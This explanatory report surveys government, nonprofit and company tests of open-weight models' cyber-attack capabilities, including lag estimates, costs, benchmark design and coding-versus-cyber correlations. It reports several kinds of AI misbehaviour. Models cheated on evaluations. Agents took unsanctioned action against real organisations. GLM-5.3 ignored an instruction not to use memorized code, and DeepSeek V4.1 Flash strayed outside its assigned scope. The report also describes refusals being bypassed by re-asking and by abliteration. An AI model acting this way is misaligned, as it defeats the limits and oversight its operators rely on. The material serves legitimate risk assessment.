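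The real gap was probably larger by June, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded the trend in April, and GLM-5.2 only matched a model from before that jump. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump, so defenders can't rely on four to seven months as a forecast of when those models will reach Mythos-level skill.

### Why the network attack gave a longer lag

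The narrow tasks are separate, so a model that fails one can still succeed at the next. The steps in The Last Ones form a chain, so a model that cannot get past step 12 gets no credit for having the skills that step 20 requires.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model completes each step with probability p and the run ends at its first failure. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps is then p³², and it completes an average of p + p² + … + p³² steps.

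| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |

Models with success rates of 95% and 98% would score almost the same on a set of separate tasks, but the second would finish the range nearly three times as often as the first. In real runs, a model can retry a failed step until its tokens run out, which improves its chance of finishing. However, some steps are much harder than others, and one of them may stop a model every time.

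A long run also tests skills that have little to do with security. The model has to keep track of the passwords it has found, drop approaches that are not working and keep working toward its goal across millions of tokens. AISI acknowledges that it cannot tell from its results whether a model stalled because it lacked the security skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan.

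The risk of misuse depends partly on why GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11. If it planned poorly, a person could do the planning and use the model for the individual steps, so its results on the narrow tasks would be the better guide to the danger. If it could not perform the next step at all, that person would already need the skill to do it. A tester could distinguish these cases by starting new runs at step 12 with all the necessary login details, but AISI did not report such a test.

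AISI treats the lag on the range as weaker evidence than the lag on the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges, though it says the results on its other ranges were broadly consistent.

### What the runs cost

The open-weight models were cheaper than the closed models they matched. AISI compared the cost of a full run on the range, and the cost per task on narrow tasks that both models solved on every attempt.

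| Models compared | Full 100-million-token run | One narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

An attacker could pay for about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro failed mostly by chance, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time. The figures for narrow tasks exclude any task that either model sometimes failed, so they provide little information about the cost of work at the limit of a model's ability.

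AISI calculated the costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other hosts. Someone who wanted to avoid all monitoring would have to rent or buy hardware and might pay more.

### What AISI left out

AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what the open-weight models can do, because it did not tune its prompts or tools to them. It does not report any attempt to fine-tune them for hacking. Refusals had little effect on the results. V4-Pro sometimes refused narrow tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

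The range was easier to attack than a well-defended network. It had no defenders watching for intruders and no security software to block them, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI had also placed vulnerabilities in it to form a path to the database.

Cheating could have affected the scores too. AISI announced in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It did not state in the study of open-weight models whether any of the open-weight or closed models' successes came from cheating. If one group cheated more often, the measured lag would be wrong.

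### Kimi K3 before its weights were due

Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3 included no separate cyber test. A week after the model's launch, UK AISI and CAISI reported its results on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores from the institutes' chart.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
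|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

K3's ExploitBench score is equivalent to about five of the 16 capability flags per flaw. A model can earn that many without gaining any control over the browser's memory. The strongest American models averaged about 12.

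K3 never reached the benchmark's final stage, arbitrary code execution. If the 41 flaws are a fair sample of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. V8 is also unusually well defended, and the ExploitGym results that Z.ai later reported for K3 suggest that the model can build exploits for some other targets.

The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at exploits may come from distillation. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little exploit work. The test results are consistent with this explanation, but also with the simpler one that Moonshot did not train K3 much on exploits.

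### One complete attack in ten

K3's complete run on The Last Ones is the most worrying result in the joint assessment. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also pointed out that such success was no longer limited to a few models, because four publicly released closed models had already completed the range. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April.

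One success in ten runs gives only a rough success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 45%. The average step reached is better evidence of K3's rank because it uses information from every run. By that measure, K3 is well ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the strongest American models.

A model that rarely succeeds could still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If K3 succeeds 10% of the time and the runs are independent, 20 runs give an 88% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, early failures might alert defenders, who could then block further attempts. The Last Ones has no penalty for alerts, so its results can't show how many attempts an attacker would get.

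The Last Ones range also falls short of Meta's threshold for autonomous attacks, which is for attacks on networks with good security, because AISI built the range to be vulnerable. K3's success shows that an open-weight model can connect all the stages of an attack, but not that it can do so against good security.

The institutes ran only some of their evaluations on K3 because of how the model was hosted. They placed it on a general scale of cyber ability using ExploitBench alone, while they placed the other models using more tasks that covered more skills. K3's position is therefore less certain, and it could be misleading if K3 is better or worse at exploits than at other cyber work. The institutes did not give a lag in months for K3.

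K3 was tested with its safeguards in place, and they did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. The American models ran without their outer safeguards, as in CAISI's own capability tests, so members of the public would get less help from them than their scores suggest.

Moonshot could have read the assessment before releasing the weights, but there is no public sign that the results influenced its decision. It later released them under a custom licence, TechInformed reported. A drawback of testing before release is that the developer may still change the model, and a new version can matter a lot. In AISI's tests, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's other range, Cooling Tower.

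### The missing follow-ups

In its July study, AISI said it intended to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro once the weights were public. The joint assessment covered The Last Ones but not the 70 narrow tasks. The institutes updated their page on 12 August, after the planned release of the weights, but the page still describes a preliminary assessment using selected tests. As of 25 November, AISI's list of posts included none about a fuller test of K3.

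The list also contains no test of GLM-5.3, so AISI has not extended its lag estimate to that model. This is a large omission because Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. AISI may have tested either model privately, as it did with open-weight models in 2025.

AISI has not explained the gap, but its cyber team had other demands on its time in the autumn. AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation, and AISI changed the security of its test systems. This may have delayed other work.

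In October, Moonshot introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to release its weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, which was higher than K3 but lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version without these measures.

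Moonshot therefore published both a cyber score and an estimate of what its precautions achieved, which it had not done in K3's model card. But the test is private, and AISI's list includes no evaluation of K3.1 Pro that could confirm the result. Moonshot also said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the company could release an open-weight model far better at hacking than any other and still meet its aim. An outside test would also need to check how easily someone could restore the missing skills by fine-tuning the model on cyber data.

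### A harder range

The Last Ones range is becoming too easy to separate the best closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol leads on the range, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that both nearly complete the attack on average. AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker.

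AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved this cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

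Zero Energy is closer than The Last Ones to the well-secured network in Meta's threshold, but it does not fully test that threshold. It had automated security software on its machines, but no security team to respond to an attack. A router error also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended.

AISI gave no results for open-weight models, although it expects to test leading models from other developers. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cited AISI reporting of a four-to-six-month lag and concluded that open-weight models would probably reach a similar level of cyber skill during 2027, Help Net Security reported. The lag he cited is slightly shorter than the range AISI published in July. His forecast also assumes that open-weight developers can match a sudden jump as quickly as they matched earlier, steadier progress. AISI could begin to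 check that assumption by running GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro on Zero Energy.

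## Tests by nonprofits, academics and companies

Governments have tested only a few open-weight models, but anyone with suitable hardware can test one after its release. Universities, nonprofits and security companies have tested them since 2024. Many measured only whether a model refuses harmful requests, which takes little more than a list of prompts. Tests of what a model can do are rarer and cost more, and the early ones used puzzles or multiple-choice questions.

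### Early tests of Llama, Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1

In 2024, researchers at Stanford University published Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that CAISI and Meta later used. They tested eight models, three of them open-weight. Without hints, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B each solved three tasks, and Llama 3 70B solved two. GPT-4o solved five and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven.

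Meta had recently reported that Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo on Meta's own small exploitation puzzles. Llama compared less favorably on Cybench's harder puzzles, although a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. Open-weight models then improved quickly. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had each scored 40% on Cybench in tests CAISI ran with its own agent.

MITRE, the American nonprofit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, tested DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of the model's release. In its *OCCULT* study (2025), R1 correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about attack methods. These questions test knowledge, so *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) overstates the result when it cites OCCULT as a demonstration of the model's offensive capabilities. CAISI later tested R1 on the practical puzzles in Cybench, and the model solved 16.7%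 of them.

The R1 test that drew the most attention measured refusals. Less than two weeks after R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave the model 50 jailbroken prompts from HarmBench, and it refused none of them. Cybercrime was only one of several topics in the sample. The result showed that R1's safeguards were weak, which DeepSeek later confirmed in its safety report. The test did not measure whether an attacker could use the answers.

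### GLM-5.2

Two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, published results on GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release, three weeks before CAISI did. Semgrep sells tools for scanning code, and Graphistry makes software for investigating security incidents. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models on the companies' tests of vulnerability discovery and investigation. Graphistry's researchers also suggested that Z.ai might have trained the model on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

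CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind the best closed models at solving puzzles and building exploits, but models differ less at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that models were already very good at finding flaws before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose clearest advance was in building exploits. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software that other AI scanners had already checked, got one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 could therefore match the best closed models at finding flaws and still be months behind them at exploiting those flaws.

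SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

The refusals weaken the capability comparison. Without a complete cyber score for Opus 4.7, SaferAI could not fully measure the gap between that model and GLM-5.2, so its estimate of the cyber lag must rest mainly on GPT-5.5 or on partial results. The refusals do show how much each model helps an attacker who simply asks. CAISI likewise found no refusals on its exploit-building tasks.

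### Irregular's long attack scenarios

Irregular has tested GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on private tasks, some of which it also uses for closed models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three suites. Atomic Tasks are bounded technical challenges, which Irregular also gave Meta's Muse Spark. CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attacks, and FrontierCyber tests open-ended vulnerability research on real targets.

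Irregular hosted K3 itself, so the tests ran without a provider's filters. K3 did well on the atomic tasks, including some on cryptography, browser exploitation and memory corruption. It was the first open-weight model to complete a CyScenarioBench scenario in Irregular's tests. GLM-5.2 had often finished the reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack, but never a whole scenario. Neither model solved anything in FrontierCyber.

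Irregular gives no percentages for K3, so readers cannot tell whether the model completed one scenario once or several regularly. It attributes the remaining gap between K3 and the best closed models less to missing security knowledge than to unreliability over long operations. AISI could not tell which of these two problems had stopped GLM-5.2 partway through AISI's simulated network.

In October 2026, Irregular reported on its test of the weights Z.ai had released for GLM-5.3, which Help Net Security describes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused no tasks and completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Completing them required moving from one compromised application to other machines and recovering from failed approaches.

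Irregular counted the scenarios GLM-5.3 solved at least once, which is hard to compare with closed models' results because developers usually report the share of all CyScenarioBench runs that succeed. Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 would score about 1% if it solved its three scenarios once each in 20 runs per scenario, the number Irregular used for Muse Spark, and 23% if it solved them every time. Assuming the scenarios were equally hard, GLM-5.3 was therefore behind Mythos Preview, but it could have been ahead of or behind Opus 4.8. The suite has also changed, since Irregular used only ten scenarios for Muse Spark.

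The scenarios also give a rough estimate of how far K3 lags behind closed models. Irregular dates the start of this progression among closed models to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. K3 followed about seven months later, which is close to the lag AISI measured on its simulated network for GLM-5.2.

### Answers from memory

Irregular separately tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Irregular reviewed transcripts of successful runs and found that the model had reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80% of them. The recalled code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes supported a conclusion it had already reached.

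A model that has memorized the original file can compare it with the altered one to look for the change. This would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original, or one in a company's private software, so a high score on planted flaws may overstate how well a model finds real ones. Cutting off internet access, a common precaution, does not prevent the comparison because the original code is already in the model's weights. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

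In another test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. This matters more to a company that wants to use GLM-5.3 for defence than to a criminal, because the company needs the model to stay within set limits.

### Two tests that disagree about DeepSeek

Anthropic published its study of GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports these capability results:

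| Model | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Anthropic's internal test of taking control of a program |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 56 of 410 runs | 6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 of 410 runs | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 0% |

ExploitBench contains 41 flaws, so 410 runs means ten attempts per flaw. The difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be chance, so the test supports Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. But Mythos Preview dates from April, and by July the strongest American models in the AISI and CAISI assessment were running their own code on about half the flaws.

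Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. One technique was abliteration, which edits a model's weights to suppress refusals. Afterward, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests. The comparison is unequal because Anthropic's customers cannot edit Claude's weights, but it reflects the access that attackers have to each model.

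Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for more AI regulation, so it has an interest in making an open-weight rival look dangerous. Outsiders can repeat its ExploitBench runs on GLM-5.3, but not its internal test. Findings from Irregular and CAISI support Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at cyber work.

The Israeli company A Security got a very different result for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The company used a public generator called ARENA to build web applications with planted vulnerabilities and realistic defences, such as firewalls and hidden pages. It built them for this test, so no model could have trained on them. It then ran its four-agent exploitation system three times with each model, on the same 100 leads each time.

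Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every vulnerability at least once. The best of the five closed models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86%.

A single vulnerability may separate first place from second in the ranking, because each application environment contained 14 vulnerabilities, and the scores of 93% and 86% match 13 and 12 out of 14. A Security tested only models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic. The agents also started from leads, which reduced how much they had to search.

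V4.1 Flash stood out more for its price, at $0.81 per confirmed vulnerability, compared with $10.49 for GLM-5.3 and $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the four exploitation agents, not the earlier search for leads, and the company calculated GLM-5.3's cost differently from the others. V4.1 Flash also strayed from its assigned lead more often than any other model, which is a drawback for a defender with permission to test only certain systems but matters little to an attacker.

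V4.1 Flash came first on web applications but scored zero on Anthropic's test of taking control of programs. Web attacks often exploit mistakes in an application's logic, while Anthropic's test required precise control over a program's memory. A tester who ran only one of the two tests would badly misjudge the model's cyber capabilities.

### How Epoch AI's cyber index works

Epoch AI addresses such uneven results with the Cyber ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It introduced the index in June 2026 as a version of its general Epoch Capabilities Index.

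The general index resembles CAISI's ability scale, but Epoch fits it to scores on whole benchmarks, where CAISI uses individual tasks. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The predicted score is

score = σ(a_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ is the same function as in CAISI's formula.

A test's steepness is how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch fits all the values together, so, as on CAISI's scale, a model doesn't need a result on every test.

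Suppose two models have capabilities of 160 and 165, and every benchmark has a steepness of 0.2. On an old benchmark with a difficulty of 140, the formula predicts scores of 98% and 99%. On a new one with a difficulty of 165, it predicts 27% and 50%. The models look nearly equal on the old benchmark even though the second is clearly stronger. Epoch AI gives this as one reason people had underestimated the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym made that difference visible.

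The June version combined about fifteen benchmarks, including AISI's narrow tasks and cyber ranges, Cybench, CVE-Bench, CyberGym, CyScenarioBench, the two exploit benchmarks, OpenAI's internal cyber ranges, and an Anthropic test on Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). Only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. The index mostly measures exploit building, because the best models already scored close to the maximum on every public test of vulnerability discovery in source code that Epoch found.

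Epoch also adjusts scores for tasks that no model could solve. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 60–70% of its 898 flaws let an attacker run their own code, so Epoch treats 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score. A model that exploits 130 flaws then scores 22% instead of 14%. For CyberGym, Epoch sets the maximum at 95% because about one in twenty descriptions is too vague. Epoch suspects this adjustment is too small, because the instructions do not make clear that a model must trigger the described flaw and no other.

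Epoch took most of the scores from other organisations, using public leaderboards, developers' release documents and values it read off charts. Some benchmarks allow one attempt at each task, while others allow 8, 12 or 16. The difficulty setting can account for this if everyone uses the same rule on a given benchmark, but it can't correct for a developer that gave its own model a better agent.

The index has another weakness for open-weight models, because AISI, OpenAI and Irregular control access to several of its benchmarks. An open-weight model has a score on those benchmarks only if one of these organisations chose to test it. The remaining evidence may come largely from the model's own developer.

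### Six months or four

Epoch published its estimate for GLM-5.3 on 16 October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind it:

| Model | Release | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3's score is between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it matches the best closed models of about March or April. Barry reported a lag of six to seven months, which counts from then to October. But Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, and counting from release to release, as AISI does, gives a lag of four to six months. CAISI's estimate of about four months is at the low end of that range, so most of the apparent disagreement seems to come from the end date each organisation used.

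The gap between releases measures how long only closed models had a new skill before anyone could download a model with it. The October gap is how far behind the best available open-weight model was at that time, and it grows every month until a better open-weight model comes out.

Both figures are less precise than they sound. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

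Another study, which 4o4-ai summarises from Import AI's account, used task length to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The researchers compiled 291 tasks from seven benchmarks and estimated, with help from ten security professionals, how long each would take an expert. The best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. GLM-5, the open-weight model in the comparison, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. The study appears to be by Lyptus Research, which also supplied some of the scores in Epoch's index, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

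### Firefox

Benchmarks don't show whether a model could attack software that people use. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code for security fixes before they reach users, and an attacker can study it in the meantime to find the flaw. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack.

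GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a malicious web page would have exposed files on the user's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The six successes are not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional flaw, which nobody had published. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October, after Epoch reported it and before Epoch published the study, so similar attacks should be harder now.

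A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A newcomer would probably pay something in between. Epoch spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome without success. This is consistent with GLM-5.3's ability to exploit individual Chrome flaws on ExploitBench, because an attack on the complete browser must also get past other layers of protection. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

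The study also incidentally tested Z.ai's safeguards. Epoch told the model the work was a security exercise but otherwise behaved like a real attacker. It ran GLM-5.3 through several providers, including Z.ai, and none refused or intervened, even though Z.ai had promised to restrict the most sensitive cyber functions.

### Qwen, Mistral and smaller models

Outside tests in 2026 focused mainly on GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek. For Mistral, the clearest academic results are still those for Mixtral from 2024 and early 2025, including a MITRE simulation in which it did better than earlier models. The Next Web reports that Mistral has since released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules. Shieldstral is a safeguard for companies that host models and does not measure what Mistral's own models can do.

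Two of the available sets of scores for Qwen come from competitors. Meta included Qwen2 72B in its autonomous attack runs in 2024, and Z.ai listed scores for Qwen3.8-Max beside those for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Alibaba's models are among the most downloaded in the world, so outsiders seem to choose which models to test by apparent strength rather than popularity.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a risk framework in 2025 with two kinds of threshold, "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The laboratory then tested leading models and reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that none had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Unlike CAISI, AISI and Epoch, it judged its results against a stated threshold. But the study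 is from July 2025, a year before K3 completed AISI's simulated attack, so its conclusion is out of date.

There is less evidence about models that run on ordinary computers. According to Epoch AI, the security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. In Anthropic's study, GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version of Z.ai's model, built multi-step exploits for known flaws at a cost of $20.40. A model this cheap to use may still be too large for a home computer.

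Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' general performance within a year. If cyber skill follows the same pattern, a home computer could run a model like Mythos Preview by spring 2027. The ability to build exploits may spread more slowly, because it takes long runs, which are hard for small models.

### Who ran the tests, and who can repeat them

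Irregular's article on K3 and Epoch's summary of the Firefox study mention no help from Moonshot or Z.ai. Testing without the developer's help protects the results from its influence, but the testers have their own interests.

| Test | Who ran it | Are the tasks public? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | A security company that also tests closed models for their developers | No |
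| Anthropic on GLM-5.3 | A competitor of Z.ai | ExploitBench is; the internal test is not |
| A Security on V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | A company that tested the models inside its own exploitation system | The generator is |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | A nonprofit, mostly using other organisations' scores | Some are |
| Epoch AI on Firefox | A nonprofit, which spent over $100,000 | The browser's code and fixes are |

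Irregular does not name a client for its K3 test. Meta had engaged it to test Muse Spark, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published results from its tests. Closed-model developers, which compete with Moonshot, are therefore an important source of Irregular's work, though that does not make its findings on K3 wrong.

Because Irregular keeps its tasks private, outsiders cannot check its scoring. Publishing the logs of each run would help, because readers could see whether a model solved the tasks in the intended way. ExploitBench published full logs for most of the models it tested, so Epoch could recalculate the scores for its index under its own rules without running the models again.

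## Whether coding scores predict cyber scores, and whether developers' figures hold up

Outside testers have covered only a few open-weight models, mostly after release. For the others, readers have the developer's coding scores and perhaps one or two cyber scores that nobody else has checked. Better coding models tend to be better at cyber work, and Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* mentions the argument that the two skills may be so closely correlated that a test of one is a useful test of the other. But models with almost the same coding scores can differ more than fourfold in how many exploits they build.

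### Coding and cyber tests by the same tester

The fairest comparison comes from CAISI, which ran both coding and cyber tests itself and gave every model the same agent and token budget on each test. The table compares two open-weight models with the closed models that outscored them. It shows each open-weight model's score as a percentage of the closed model's, and how many times higher the closed model's odds of success were.

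| Test | V4 Pro as a share of GPT-5.5 | Odds gap | GLM-5.2 as a share of Mythos Preview | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public coding) | 91% | 1.5× | 84% | 2.8× |
| PortBench (held-out coding) | 56% | 4.5× | 52% | 5.6× |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 45% | 5.2× | 60% | 2.9× |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | – | – | 37% | 4.9× |

V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5.5 on coding but far below it on the hacking puzzles. It scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5, and solved 32% of the puzzles, compared with 71%.

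The percentages exaggerate the difference between coding and cyber, because a weaker model can score close to a stronger one on any easy test. Odds partly correct for this, although they are only rough for PortBench and ExploitBench, which give partial credit. For V4 Pro, the odds gap was about as large on the puzzles as on PortBench, but unusually small on SWE-bench Verified. For GLM-5.2, the gap was no larger on the puzzles than on SWE-bench Verified, so much of its apparent drop from 84% to 60% comes from the puzzles being harder.

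Coding scores can also rank models in a different order from cyber scores. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified by 87.1% to 81.0%, but GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the puzzles and Opus solved 48.4%. Both differences are too large to be due to chance. PortBench ranked the two models in the same order as the puzzles, with 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 60.7% for Opus.

CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation adds scores for GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, bringing the number of models with results on all three tests to seven. Across these models, puzzle scores have a correlation of about 0.75 with SWE-bench Verified and 0.97 with PortBench, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. V4 Pro's puzzle score is an estimate, but leaving the model out barely changes either figure. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and much of the difference between the two correlations comes from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.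 Still, the results suggest that a hard coding test with private tasks can predict puzzle-solving fairly well.

PortBench is a worse guide to exploit building. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were almost level on PortBench, at 78.0% and 80.1%, but scored 40.7% and 57.2% on ExploitBench. Developers also can't publish their own PortBench scores, because CAISI keeps the tasks private.

### Coding and exploit scores on GLM-5.3's card

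Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* compares more recent models. The table shows each model's scores on two of the card's coding benchmarks and the number of ExploitGym tasks it solved with the six-hour limit.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE | ExploitGym tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 72.7% | 293 |
| Claude Fable 5, as labelled by Z.ai | 88.0% | 69.7% | 247 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2% | 66.9% | 130 |
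| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 67.5% | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0% | 46.2% | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.6% | 56.6% | 26 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 score within a point of each other on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than four times as many exploit tasks as K3. DeepSWE separates the models better, but K3 and GLM-5.3 also score almost the same on it, even though GLM-5.3 solved nearly twice as many exploit tasks as K3. Qwen3.8-Max and Opus 4.8 are within two points of each other on both coding tests, but Opus solved 120 exploit tasks and Qwen solved 26.

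Scores on different cyber tests can diverge as much as coding and cyber scores do. Qwen and Opus both score about 78% on CyberGym, so publishing that score would not have helped readers much in judging how well a model builds exploits. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, the V4-Pro preview matched Opus 4.5 on narrow cyber tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on a simulated network attack.

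Estimating cyber ability from coding scores could lead to errors in either direction. The V4-Pro preview and K3 were weaker at cyber work than their coding scores suggested, so a reader relying on those scores would have overestimated the danger. The same reader could have underestimated the danger from GLM-5.3, which scored only seven points higher than GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but solved more than three times as many exploit tasks.

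### Why the scores diverge

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is nearly saturated, so the best models have little room to improve on it. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% on it but only 4.6% on the harder version 3.0, where GLM-5.3 scored 28.3%, Fable 5 33.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 34.6%. On version 3.0, as on the exploit tests, GLM-5.3 is well ahead of GLM-5.2, and both trail the closed models. Saturation therefore explains much of why the models appear equal in coding, but it does not explain why K3 and GLM-5.3 are level on DeepSWE, where scores range from 46% to 73%.

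Contamination, where a model has seen test material during training, could also inflate the public coding scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that models could recall some of the original fixes. Cyber tests have the same problem. According to Help Net Security, Irregular advises that any evaluation using open-source code should account for the model's familiarity with that code, since developers use such code in both initial and later stages of training.

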